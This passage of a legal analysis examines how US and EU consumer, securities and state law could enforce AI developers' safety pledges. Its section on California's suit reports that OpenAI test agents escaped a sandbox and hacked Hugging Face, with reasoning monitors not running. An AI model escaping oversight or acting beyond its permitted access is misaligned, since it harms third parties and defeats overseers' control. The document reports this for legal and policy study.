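A careful developer would avoid the argument by publishing the amended framework before releasing the model. It would then only have to give the public a justification, and a sentence about competitors that publish no such reports might be enough. Amending the framework after the release would not undo the violation. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would probably have to record the missing report as a departure from the framework, unless the developer had removed the pledge before the release.

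## When breaking a public pledge is unlawful deception

A developer that leaves a safety promise out of its SB 53 framework can still break the law if the promise misleads its customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every line of business in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it since 1998 against companies that broke their own privacy promises, though it mentions neither AI nor voluntary codes. The European Union has a comparable law with a specific rule on codes of conduct.

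### The FTC's test for deception

The Policy Statement on Deception, a letter from the FTC (1983) to a congressional committee, sets out the test. The agency must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that is material to them.

A representation can be express or implied. A ladder maker might print "holds 150 kilograms" on the box, or imply it by showing a very heavy man standing on the top rung. The FTC judges the overall impression, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. An omission counts if it makes the rest of the message misleading. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

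Companies aren't responsible for every silly misunderstanding. The statement borrows an example about Danish pastry. A few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark, but an American bakery doesn't deceive consumers by selling it under that name. A false reading can still be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to count as deception. When a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would take it.

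A point is material if it is likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that companies don't advertise things their customers don't care about. It also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. The FTC does not need to prove that the deception injured anyone, according to an FTC staff outline in materials from the advertisers' association ANA (2025).

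### Why safety pledges are hard cases

A developer's statement that it tested a model for cyber risks is true or false when published, but a promise to test its next model is not yet either. In private fraud cases, American courts usually require proof that the speaker never intended to keep the promise, because people can honestly change their minds. The FTC has an easier task, since its 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices. It also often argues that a promise implies something about the present, such as that the company has procedures for keeping it.

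In 2001, the drug company Eli Lilly revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders about the antidepressant Prozac. The disclosure was accidental, but the FTC alleged that Lilly's privacy promise was deceptive because it implied precautions that the company had not taken. Lilly settled. The same reasoning would fit a developer that promised safety tests and never hired anyone to run them. It would be weaker against a developer that made proper preparations to keep its promise and then changed its mind.

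The FTC could also treat a broken promise as an unfair practice. The pest control company Orkin guaranteed customers a fixed annual fee for termite protection, then raised it in 1980 for about 207,000 of them. The FTC treated this as unfair, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988. But a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Orkin's customers paid over $7 million extra, while an AI company's failure to publish a safety report seldom costs its customers anything.

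Vague promises may be puffery, meaning claims so general or exaggerated that ordinary consumers don't take them seriously. The FTC usually ignores puffery, but whether a phrase qualifies depends on context. When the seller of a television antenna defended the words "electronic miracle" as puffery, the FTC disagreed, because the phrase lent weight to other grossly exaggerated claims. For an AI developer, "we put safety first" is almost certainly puffery, while "outside experts test every model before release" is not. Many real pledges fall between these, such as a promise to prioritise research on risks to society. A statement of opinion, such as "we believe this model is safe", can still be deceptive if the company doesn't honestly believe it, or if readers would reasonably assume that it is based on tests the company never ran.

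Materiality is probably the hardest element to prove, because a promise to keep a model from helping with biological weapons protects the public, and a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet may never have heard of it. The FTC doesn't have to show that a particular buyer relied on the promise, and it presumes that express claims are material. The developer could try to rebut that presumption by showing that customers choose models on price and performance. But safety promises may be more like "Made in USA" labels and environmental claims, which the FTC polices even when they have no bearing on how well the product works. Surveys would help the FTC, as would contracts in which business customers ask about a developer's safety framework. A developer that uses its safety record to win customers would also have trouble arguing that they don't care about it.

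Developers also make many of their promises to governments, or in technical documents that few customers read. The US Constitution protects political speech much more strongly than advertising, so the FTC must show that a statement is commercial. It traditionally relies on factors from its 1988 decision about R.J. Reynolds, a tobacco company that had paid newspapers to print what looked like an opinion piece about smoking and heart disease (FTC, 2016). The FTC decided that such a piece could be commercial speech. In 2002 California's highest court took a similar view, under state law, of Nike's press releases and letters to universities about conditions in its factories, because Nike was describing its own business to likely buyers. Nike settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. On this reasoning, a promise looks much more like advertising on a company's product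 pages than in an executive's speech at the White House, which looks mostly political.

### The record with privacy promises

Privacy is the best precedent because the United States has no general federal privacy law. Companies wrote their own privacy policies, mostly by choice, and the FTC then held them to those policies. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, the FTC alleged that GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, had passed on members' details without permission after promising not to.

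By 2014 the FTC had brought more than 170 privacy-related complaints, according to Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*. Nearly all of them ended in settlements. Solove and Hartzog found that lawyers study these settlements much as they would judgments and advise their clients accordingly. But judges have tested few of the FTC's theories, so the law might prove less settled than it looks if an AI developer with enough money to litigate challenged the FTC's reading.

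Many of the easiest cases concerned the US-EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary scheme that began in 2000. American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they certified to the Department of Commerce each year that they followed a set of privacy principles. In 2008 an Australian consultancy, Galexia, found about 200 companies that claimed to be members but weren't. The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor case in 2009. In January 2014 it settled with twelve companies, including three American football teams, that had kept advertising their certification after letting it lapse. It had brought 39 cases by the time the EU's highest court struck down the scheme in 2015.

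Nearly all of those cases were about false claims of membership, which an official could prove by comparing a website with the government's list. Only a few concerned what members did with people's data. The FTC therefore policed false claims of membership much better than it enforced the scheme's principles, which presumably mattered more to Europeans.

### How a first breach leads to an order and a later one to a fine

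The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order that typically lasts 20 years and forbids the company from misleading people on the same subject again. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek a civil penalty, now just over $50,000 per violation. Each day or each misled customer may count as a separate violation, so penalties can add up quickly.

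| Company | Promise behind the first order (2011) | Later breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | To ask Gmail users before using their information for a new purpose | Tracked users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not | $22.5 million (2012) |
| Facebook | To keep information private when users chose that setting | Shared users' data with apps that their friends used, despite their settings | $5 billion (2019) |
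| Twitter | To protect users' private information | Used phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertising | $150 million (2022) |

One count in the Google case concerned a voluntary code. Google had said that it followed the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group, which required members to disclose how they collected and used data. The FTC alleged that Google had not made the required disclosure, so its claim to follow the code was false. Google denied liability and settled for about as much as it earned in five hours. The case is the closest the FTC has come to fining a company for breaking a voluntary code, but the FTC had two advantages that it would lack against most AI developers. The 2011 order already prohibited Google from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programmes. The code count also accompanied stronger allegations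 about tracking, and the settlement didn't divide the money between them.

The FTC's 2011 complaint against Facebook is an even closer parallel to AI safety testing. Facebook charged app developers a fee for its "Verified Apps" programme and told users that it had checked the security of these apps. The FTC alleged that Facebook had scrutinised them no more than any other app. An AI developer that advertised safety evaluations it had never run would be making a similar claim.

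The order required Facebook to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported in 2017 that the programme was working effectively. A year later the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC approved the $5 billion settlement by three votes to two. The dissenting commissioners objected that it did not change Facebook's business model and shielded its executives. Investors had expected worse, and the share price rose when newspapers reported the amount.

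The 2019 order also required an independent privacy committee of the board, a new outside assessor and regular certifications from Mark Zuckerberg. These measures look much like those in the 2026 White House accord. Unlike the accord, the order can lead to penalties if Facebook ignores it, but it came only after a broken promise, an earlier order and further violations.

### The Supreme Court's limit on refunds

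Until 2021, the FTC could at least make many first offenders refund consumers. It relied on a provision that allows federal courts to issue injunctions, and for decades judges had read that provision to allow refunds too. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a payday lender challenged a lower court's order to pay $1.27 billion, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision allows only injunctions.

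The FTC can still obtain refunds when a company breaks one of the agency's specific rules. Otherwise, the agency must first win an order in its own administrative proceedings, then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This takes years, and breaking an ambiguous safety pledge might well not meet that standard.

Refunds may matter less for AI safety pledges than for payday loans, because many people use chatbots for free and it is hard to put a price on an unpublished report. The lack of a fine for a first breach is the bigger gap. Not fining a first breach is fair to a small company that misunderstood a vague standard, but a large developer deciding whether to delay a valuable model for a month of testing would have little to fear except an order and bad publicity. State consumer laws often allow penalties for a first offence,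 which is one reason the attorneys general who have sued OpenAI matter.

### Whether AI commitments are enforceable promises

Four days after seven companies made voluntary AI commitments at the White House in July 2023, a former FTC official argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the FTC could enforce them. Executives had publicly affirmed the commitments, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had discussed them on their own websites. The FTC had already acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and advertising codes, and it would judge the companies' statements by their overall message to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer". The former official conceded that many commitments were vague or referred to future action, but argued that the FTC could immediately enforce the commitments to test models for the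 listed risks and to report what the models could and could not do.

It was right to be selective. A company could object that it had made most of the promises to the government, that they covered only models more powerful than those then available, and that words like "prioritising" had no definite meaning. The commitment to report capabilities avoids most of these objections, but Wang and colleagues found that every company was already keeping it. The FTC could add more on testing and the security of model weights, because it can demand internal records that academics couldn't see. The article predicted that the FTC would probably enforce the commitments, but more than three years later the agency does not appear to have brought a case over any of them.

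The 2026 White House accord sets deadlines, which makes a breach easier to identify. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the FTC can enforce these commitments too. If a company falsely told its customers in January that it had hired an external auditor, the FTC's case would be as simple as those over lapsed Safe Harbor certificates. The case would be harder if the company missed the deadline but made no such claim, because the FTC would have to show that customers knew about the accord and cared. The companies only "aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, so missing that date would hardly make the original statement false.

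### The FTC's current policy on AI

The Trump administration has told the FTC to be careful with AI companies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 required a review of earlier FTC investigations and orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, about a year after making it. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the agency concluded that Rytr had not itself deceived anyone and that the possibility of misuse was not enough to justify the order.

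The FTC has continued to act on false claims about what AI products can do or earn. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent tests put it at 53% on general content. Air AI agreed to an $18 million judgment over its promises of income and refunds to small businesses. Other companies advertised a service that they said listened to conversations through people's phones, when they were reselling email lists. These cases suggest that the current FTC would be willing to bring a complaint against a developer for lying about its safety tests, but they give less reason to expect one over a broken promise to run tests in future.

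On 1 July 2026 the FTC went further in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), arguing that an AI company may deceive users if it secretly steers a model's answers towards aims they wouldn't expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. Ordinary errors generally do not raise this concern, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2026). A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims clearly, but a disclosure buried in the terms of service is not enough.

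Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) points out that the FTC found the promise of accuracy in the companies' own marketing. If general marketing about helpful answers amounts to a promise of accuracy, the FTC would have trouble dismissing a specific safety pledge as puffery. The proposal also creates a risk for developers that train their models to avoid dangerous answers, since they would have to make that aim clear to users. Most publish rules on refusals, but ordinary users may not see them.

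Critics attacked the evidence and constitutional basis for the FTC's proposed policy statement. Fentonmiller's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objected that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and argued that the First Amendment protects how companies shape a chatbot's answers. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) noted that all but one of the FTC's examples were hypothetical, and the real one was an ordinary false claim about a product's abilities. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". A policy statement doesn't bind courts, so the FTC would still have to persuade a judge. The objection about evidence seems fair, because the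 FTC normally relies on a survey or similar evidence when an implied claim isn't obvious.

### The FTC's independence and its investigation of AI developers

The president now has direct control over the people who would enforce a pledge. For 90 years, presidents could dismiss FTC commissioners only for neglecting their duties or behaving badly. President Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without any such reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could do so (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Lawyers at the firm Wiley wrote in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control makes enforcement more responsive to changes of administration.

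The White House arranged the 2026 accord and also controls the main federal agency that could punish a company for misleading customers about it. This may help enforcement while the administration is annoyed with AI developers, but weaken it once the administration wants something from them. A future president could also drop an enforcement order, as the Rytr case shows.

For now the FTC is fairly active. On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan reported that the testing non-profit METR was also under investigation. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded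 documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency wanted marketing materials and records on security incidents and safeguards, and planned to make senior executives testify.

The request for marketing materials matters most for safety pledges because it would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, argued in 2024 for giving AI companies room to innovate, but by September 2026 he was warning that they are responsible for what their agents do. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint in this investigation, and it has apparently never brought a case against a frontier developer for breaking a safety pledge.

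### The European rule on breaking a code

European law covers broken codes expressly. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct is misleading if three conditions hold:

- The commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified".
- The company has agreed to follow the code and indicates this in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement.
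- The breach is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken.

The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair whatever their effect on consumers. These include falsely claiming to have signed a code and falsely claiming that a public body has endorsed one. A European authority faced with the lapsed Safe Harbor certificates could have used the blacklist without proving that the certificates mattered to consumers.

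The EU code for general-purpose AI probably counts as a code of conduct under the directive, which defines one as a set of rules that companies undertake to follow but national law does not impose. Suppose a signatory advertises a chatbot to Europeans as complying with the code, then reports a serious cybersecurity breach after three weeks instead of five days. Although the AI Act sets no fine for breaking the code alone, a national consumer authority might be able to act, because the deadline is firm and anyone with the dates can check whether it was met. Commitments that depend on what a company considers appropriate would be much harder to enforce this way. A company like xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, would also have to avoid giving consumers the impression that it had accepted the whole code.

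A developer can avoid the code rule by signing a code and never mentioning it to consumers. That is defensible because consumer law exists to protect purchasing decisions, but it means that developers who tell consumers about the code take on more legal risk than those who don't. Few published decisions appear to rest on the rule, so it is unclear how strictly a court would read "firm" in a document about AI risk.

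National authorities enforce the directive, and most can fine a company for a first breach. When several of them act together against an infringement that affects consumers across the EU, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. For a large AI developer, this could be far more than the $1 million maximum under SB 53.

### A stricter rule for environmental promises

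Since 27 September 2026, the EU has treated environmental promises more strictly than other promises. A 2024 amendment to the directive covers claims about future environmental performance, such as "climate neutral by 2035". A company that makes such a claim to consumers must have clear, objective and verifiable commitments, set out in a public plan with measurable targets, deadlines and the resources to meet them. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and the company must make the findings available to consumers.

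This largely solves the problem with promises about the future. A company without a proper plan is already at fault if its claim is likely to affect consumers' decisions, so an authority doesn't have to wait until 2035 or guess what the directors intended. Legislators acted after years of vague corporate promises about net zero emissions, and AI developers' promises have some of the same weaknesses.

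No equivalent rule exists for AI safety. Under such a rule, a developer that pledged "we will keep our most capable models under human control" would need a schedule, a budget and an outside expert's published findings. Some developers would probably respond by promising less. Experts can also measure a model's tendency to evade control far less reliably than a factory's emissions. But the rule would work well for commitments to do something specific by a certain date, such as hiring an auditor.

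### The sample pledge in both systems

The sample pledge of a safeguards report is too specific to be puffery. In the United States, the FTC's case would be strongest if the developer left the pledge on its website after releasing a high-risk model without a report. Readers would then reasonably but falsely believe that every high-risk model on sale had one. The FTC would presume that an express promise about safety was material, and the developer could try to rebut that presumption by showing that its customers had never noticed the promise.

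The developer would have a better defence if it had deleted the pledge before the release. In 2004 the FTC objected when Gateway Learning, the seller of "Hooked on Phonics", weakened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data that customers had provided under the old one. The AI developer holds nothing comparable, except perhaps annual fees that customers had paid in advance partly because of the pledge.

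Even if the FTC won, the developer would probably pay nothing at first. An order would bar it from misleading people about its safety practices and might require regular outside assessments. If it kept advertising the pledge and released its next high-risk model without a report, the FTC could seek penalties.

In Europe, the code rule probably wouldn't apply, because one sentence on a company's website is hardly a code of conduct. An authority could instead rely on the directive's general ban on misleading consumers, which specifically covers false information about "the extent of the trader's commitments". If the pledge came from an industry code, the developer's rating of the model would make the pledge easy to verify, but the authority would also have to find an advertisement or similar statement in which the developer told consumers it followed the code.

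The authority would still have to show a likely effect on consumers' decisions. The EU's highest court interprets this requirement broadly. In 2013 it held that deciding to enter a shop counts, so deciding to try a chatbot may too. The developer could then be fined for its first breach. However, the directive protects only private consumers, so a bank that chose the model because of the pledge would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The FTC, by contrast, has often brought cases on behalf of small businesses.

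## Lawsuits by states and investors over safety statements

State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a company's first deceptive statement, which the FTC usually can't. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices and its public statements about them. Investors can also sue when misleading statements about safety cost them money, and those suits will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public.

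### California's claims against OpenAI

The case arose from the July incident in which AI agents escaped an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

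Bonta's first claim is under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Nike was sued under the same law over its statements about factory conditions. A statement only has to be likely to mislead people, as under the FTC's test for deception, so the attorney general doesn't have to prove intent or that a customer suffered a loss.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from escaping and doing damage. He says it also claimed to run its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. But he alleges that OpenAI left safeguards out of its experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

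Most of these statements describe what OpenAI was doing at the time, so they are easier to prove false than a promise about a future model. However, the escape alone doesn't show that OpenAI had no sandbox.

The allegation about monitoring looks stronger. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, collected the company's disclosures about the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI would have trouble defending itself if it had told the public that it watched such tests constantly. It would have a better defence if it had promised monitoring only for the agents its employees use in their work.

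Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", though he doesn't name them in the complaint's opening paragraphs. Breaking an internal rule is relevant to a deception claim if OpenAI published the rule or told people that it followed it. Otherwise, breaking the rule is not in itself deceptive, because customers who never saw it can't have relied on it.

Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example of a published rule. In it, OpenAI said it would set out safeguards for "critical" models before any model reached that level. It then rated Astra critical for cyberattacks without having updated the document. In August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework, and it slowed some training in the meantime. That was a responsible reaction, but it came after the rating instead of before it, which anyone can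 check from the dates.

### The nuisance claim, the remedies and OpenAI's reply

Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms health or interferes with the use of property for a considerable number of people. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta argues OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Bonta could have made this claim even if OpenAI had never promised anything about safety.

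In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable under nuisance law for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. The case against OpenAI is harder in one respect, because much of the danger Bonta describes lies in attacks that haven't happened, whereas the paint was already on the walls of many houses.

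Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reported that the state was also seeking damages, but the complaint's title doesn't list damages.

California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. SB 53 has a far higher maximum per violation, but a missed safety test may count as only one violation, while a misleading sentence repeated in thousands of places could count as thousands.

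OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The argument about other labs is a poor answer to the deception claim, since other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's statements true. It may help more against the claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair, because a court could ask what any developer knew how to prevent.

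The two sides also disagree about the investigation that came before the suit. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively and would continue to. The state should at least get more documents through the suit, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce them. No court appears to have ruled on any of the claims.

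### Why California relied on older laws

Bonta cites the unfair competition law and the nuisance statute in the complaint's caption, but he doesn't mention SB 53 there or in the opening paragraphs, so he does not seem to be seeking that law's own penalties. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a violation of almost any other statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law.

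Because the July hack hurt nobody, it apparently fell outside SB 53's reporting rule, and The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the law's enforcement rules did not cover it either. The duty to follow a published framework might not apply as well. Not For Private Gain reads OpenAI's legal framework as applying largely to models deployed outside the company, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers internal ones. The difference matters because one of the models behind the escaped agents was unreleased. The state could cite the legal framework's line about sandboxing, but that framework covers the July test less clearly than the Preparedness Framework does.

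The unfair competition law has no such limits. It applies to misleading statements by any business on any subject, including a loss of control. OpenAI could object that legislators wrote a specific law on AI incidents and chose to leave this kind out. California's Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Cel-Tech* (1999). It held that courts may not use the unfair competition law against conduct that legislators have expressly permitted, but that merely failing to prohibit conduct does not permit it. On that reasoning, the gap in SB 53 probably doesn't protect OpenAI.

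### The undertakings from OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta already had some of OpenAI's safety promises in a signed agreement. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Bonta supervises charitable assets in California, so he could have objected. He agreed not to on terms that both sides signed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones on safety are:

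- When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.
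- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

The company must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained similar conditions. One of them, described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), gave the nonprofit a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, do not sit on the company's board.

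OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the attorney general's consent, and both sides agreed that San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes. These promises are therefore harder to escape than most other AI safety promises. A developer can withdraw from the EU code or rewrite its SB 53 framework whenever it likes. If the sample pledge of a safeguards report were in an agreement like this one, the developer could not delete it the day before releasing a high-risk model.

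The agreement sets no fines, so a breach would probably lead at first to a court order to comply. Some terms are also too vague to enforce easily. For example, OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which almost any measure would satisfy.

The little public evidence on compliance is mixed. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally asked for model delays twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. But Not For Private Gain found no public information showing that the committee had its own staff, or what it knew about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face attack. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is private. In September, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only on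 the nonprofit's board.

In his November suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Proving this would not be enough to prove a breach of the first undertaking, which governs decisions by directors. Engineers may have made the choices that led to the escape without consulting the board, so Bonta would need evidence of what the directors knew and why they let the tests continue.

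This way of making promises binding depends on the company needing something from a regulator. OpenAI needed Bonta's agreement because it began as a charity, and most of its competitors have never been charities. A merger or a large government contract might give officials similar leverage over another developer, but only while the company needs their approval.

### Claims about ChatGPT and about the July attack

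Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, several weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped people plan mass shootings, encouraged vulnerable users to kill themselves and made children dependent on it. The state also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts in the case: four for deceptive and unfair practices, one for fraudulent misrepresentation, two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance. Most of the injuries Florida describes come from conversations with ChatGPT, and the state could pursue the negligence and product liability counts even if OpenAI had never advertised the chatbot as safe.

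The deception counts concern what OpenAI told people. Florida quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a court could easily treat as puffery. The state has a stronger claim over OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, because parents might well rely on them when deciding what their children may use. Florida also complains that advertisements showed ChatGPT running farms and managing people's healthcare without mentioning that it makes mistakes, though this is more about reliability than a safety pledge. According to State AG Report, the state wants damages, refunds, civil penalties, OpenAI's profits and an injunction.

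Eight more states sued in October. Boone summarises them as alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. These suits are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

By contrast, a letter to Altman from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues is entirely about the July incident. On 3 August they told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws. They asked it to preserve eleven categories of documents and to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. They also demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. The attorneys general didn't identify any public promise that OpenAI had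 broken, so their complaint was about its conduct. A letter like this can't force a company to stop its tests, but a company that destroys the documents after receiving it could face penalties in a later lawsuit.

All 15 signers of the letter are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so interest in these cases doesn't depend on one party. That may make state enforcement steadier than enforcement by an FTC that answers to the president.

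A suit filed by four nonprofits in November took the opposite approach from a normal deception case. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) relies heavily on the developers' own warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, and argues that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have no realistic plan to prevent one. The nonprofits are suing under the same law as Bonta, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have also had to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property.

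### Why courts reject claims based on ethics codes

Investors sometimes sue over the same statements as states do, but for different losses. The main American rule against securities fraud requires them to show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Judges dismiss many of these cases early because they decide that no reasonable investor would have relied on the statement.

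Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor found that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and investors argued that the company's ethics code had misled them about how its executives behaved. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against them, calling such a code "inherently aspirational". Listed companies must publish an ethics code or explain why they have none, so the opposite ruling could have made a company liable for fraud nearly every time an executive broke its code. Hewlett-Packard had publicised its code after an earlier spying scandal, but the court held that this did not turn the code's goals into statements of fact.

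The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had established policies and procedures for complying with Medicare's rules. In January 2016 the government barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious failures, some of which threatened patients' health. Investors sued, but in 2019 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of their case, finding the statements too generic to rely on.

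The Cigna ruling is more worrying than the Hewlett-Packard ruling for anyone hoping to enforce AI pledges this way, because having compliance procedures sounds like a fact that someone could check, whereas an ethics code is mostly about values. A developer that tells investors it has "established processes to assess severe risks" might get the same protection as Cigna even if the processes work badly. The Hewlett-Packard ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters.

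### Safety statements that survived dismissal

Massey Energy, an American coal company, published its injury rate and told investors that its safety record was better than the industry average. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that Massey had understated the injury rate and hidden how often it broke safety rules. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey later settled for $265 million. Massey had also described safety as a priority, which on its own would probably have been puffery, but a published injury rate can be proved false.

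After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, BP promised to improve safety and told investors that it was introducing a new safety management system across its operations. In April 2010, another explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by a contractor. Investors alleged that BP had known its system would not cover contractor-owned rigs. A judge in Houston dismissed many of their claims but allowed others to proceed, including claims about the system's scope.

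Those investors still had trouble recovering their losses. In 2015 an appeals court refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a group, because some might have bought the shares even knowing the true risk. BP's $175 million settlement in 2016 went to people who had bought after the explosion, when the company was understating how much oil was leaking.

The Brazilian mining company Vale told investors that outside auditors had certified its dams as stable. In January 2019 a dam near Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. Investors alleged that Vale had known the dam was unsafe, and in 2020 a federal judge in Brooklyn let claims over its safety statements proceed. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, also sued, alleging that Vale had obtained stability certificates improperly, and Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle. An AI developer that hires an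 auditor under the 2026 White House accord and advertises the auditor's approval could also be liable if it kept important test results from the auditor.

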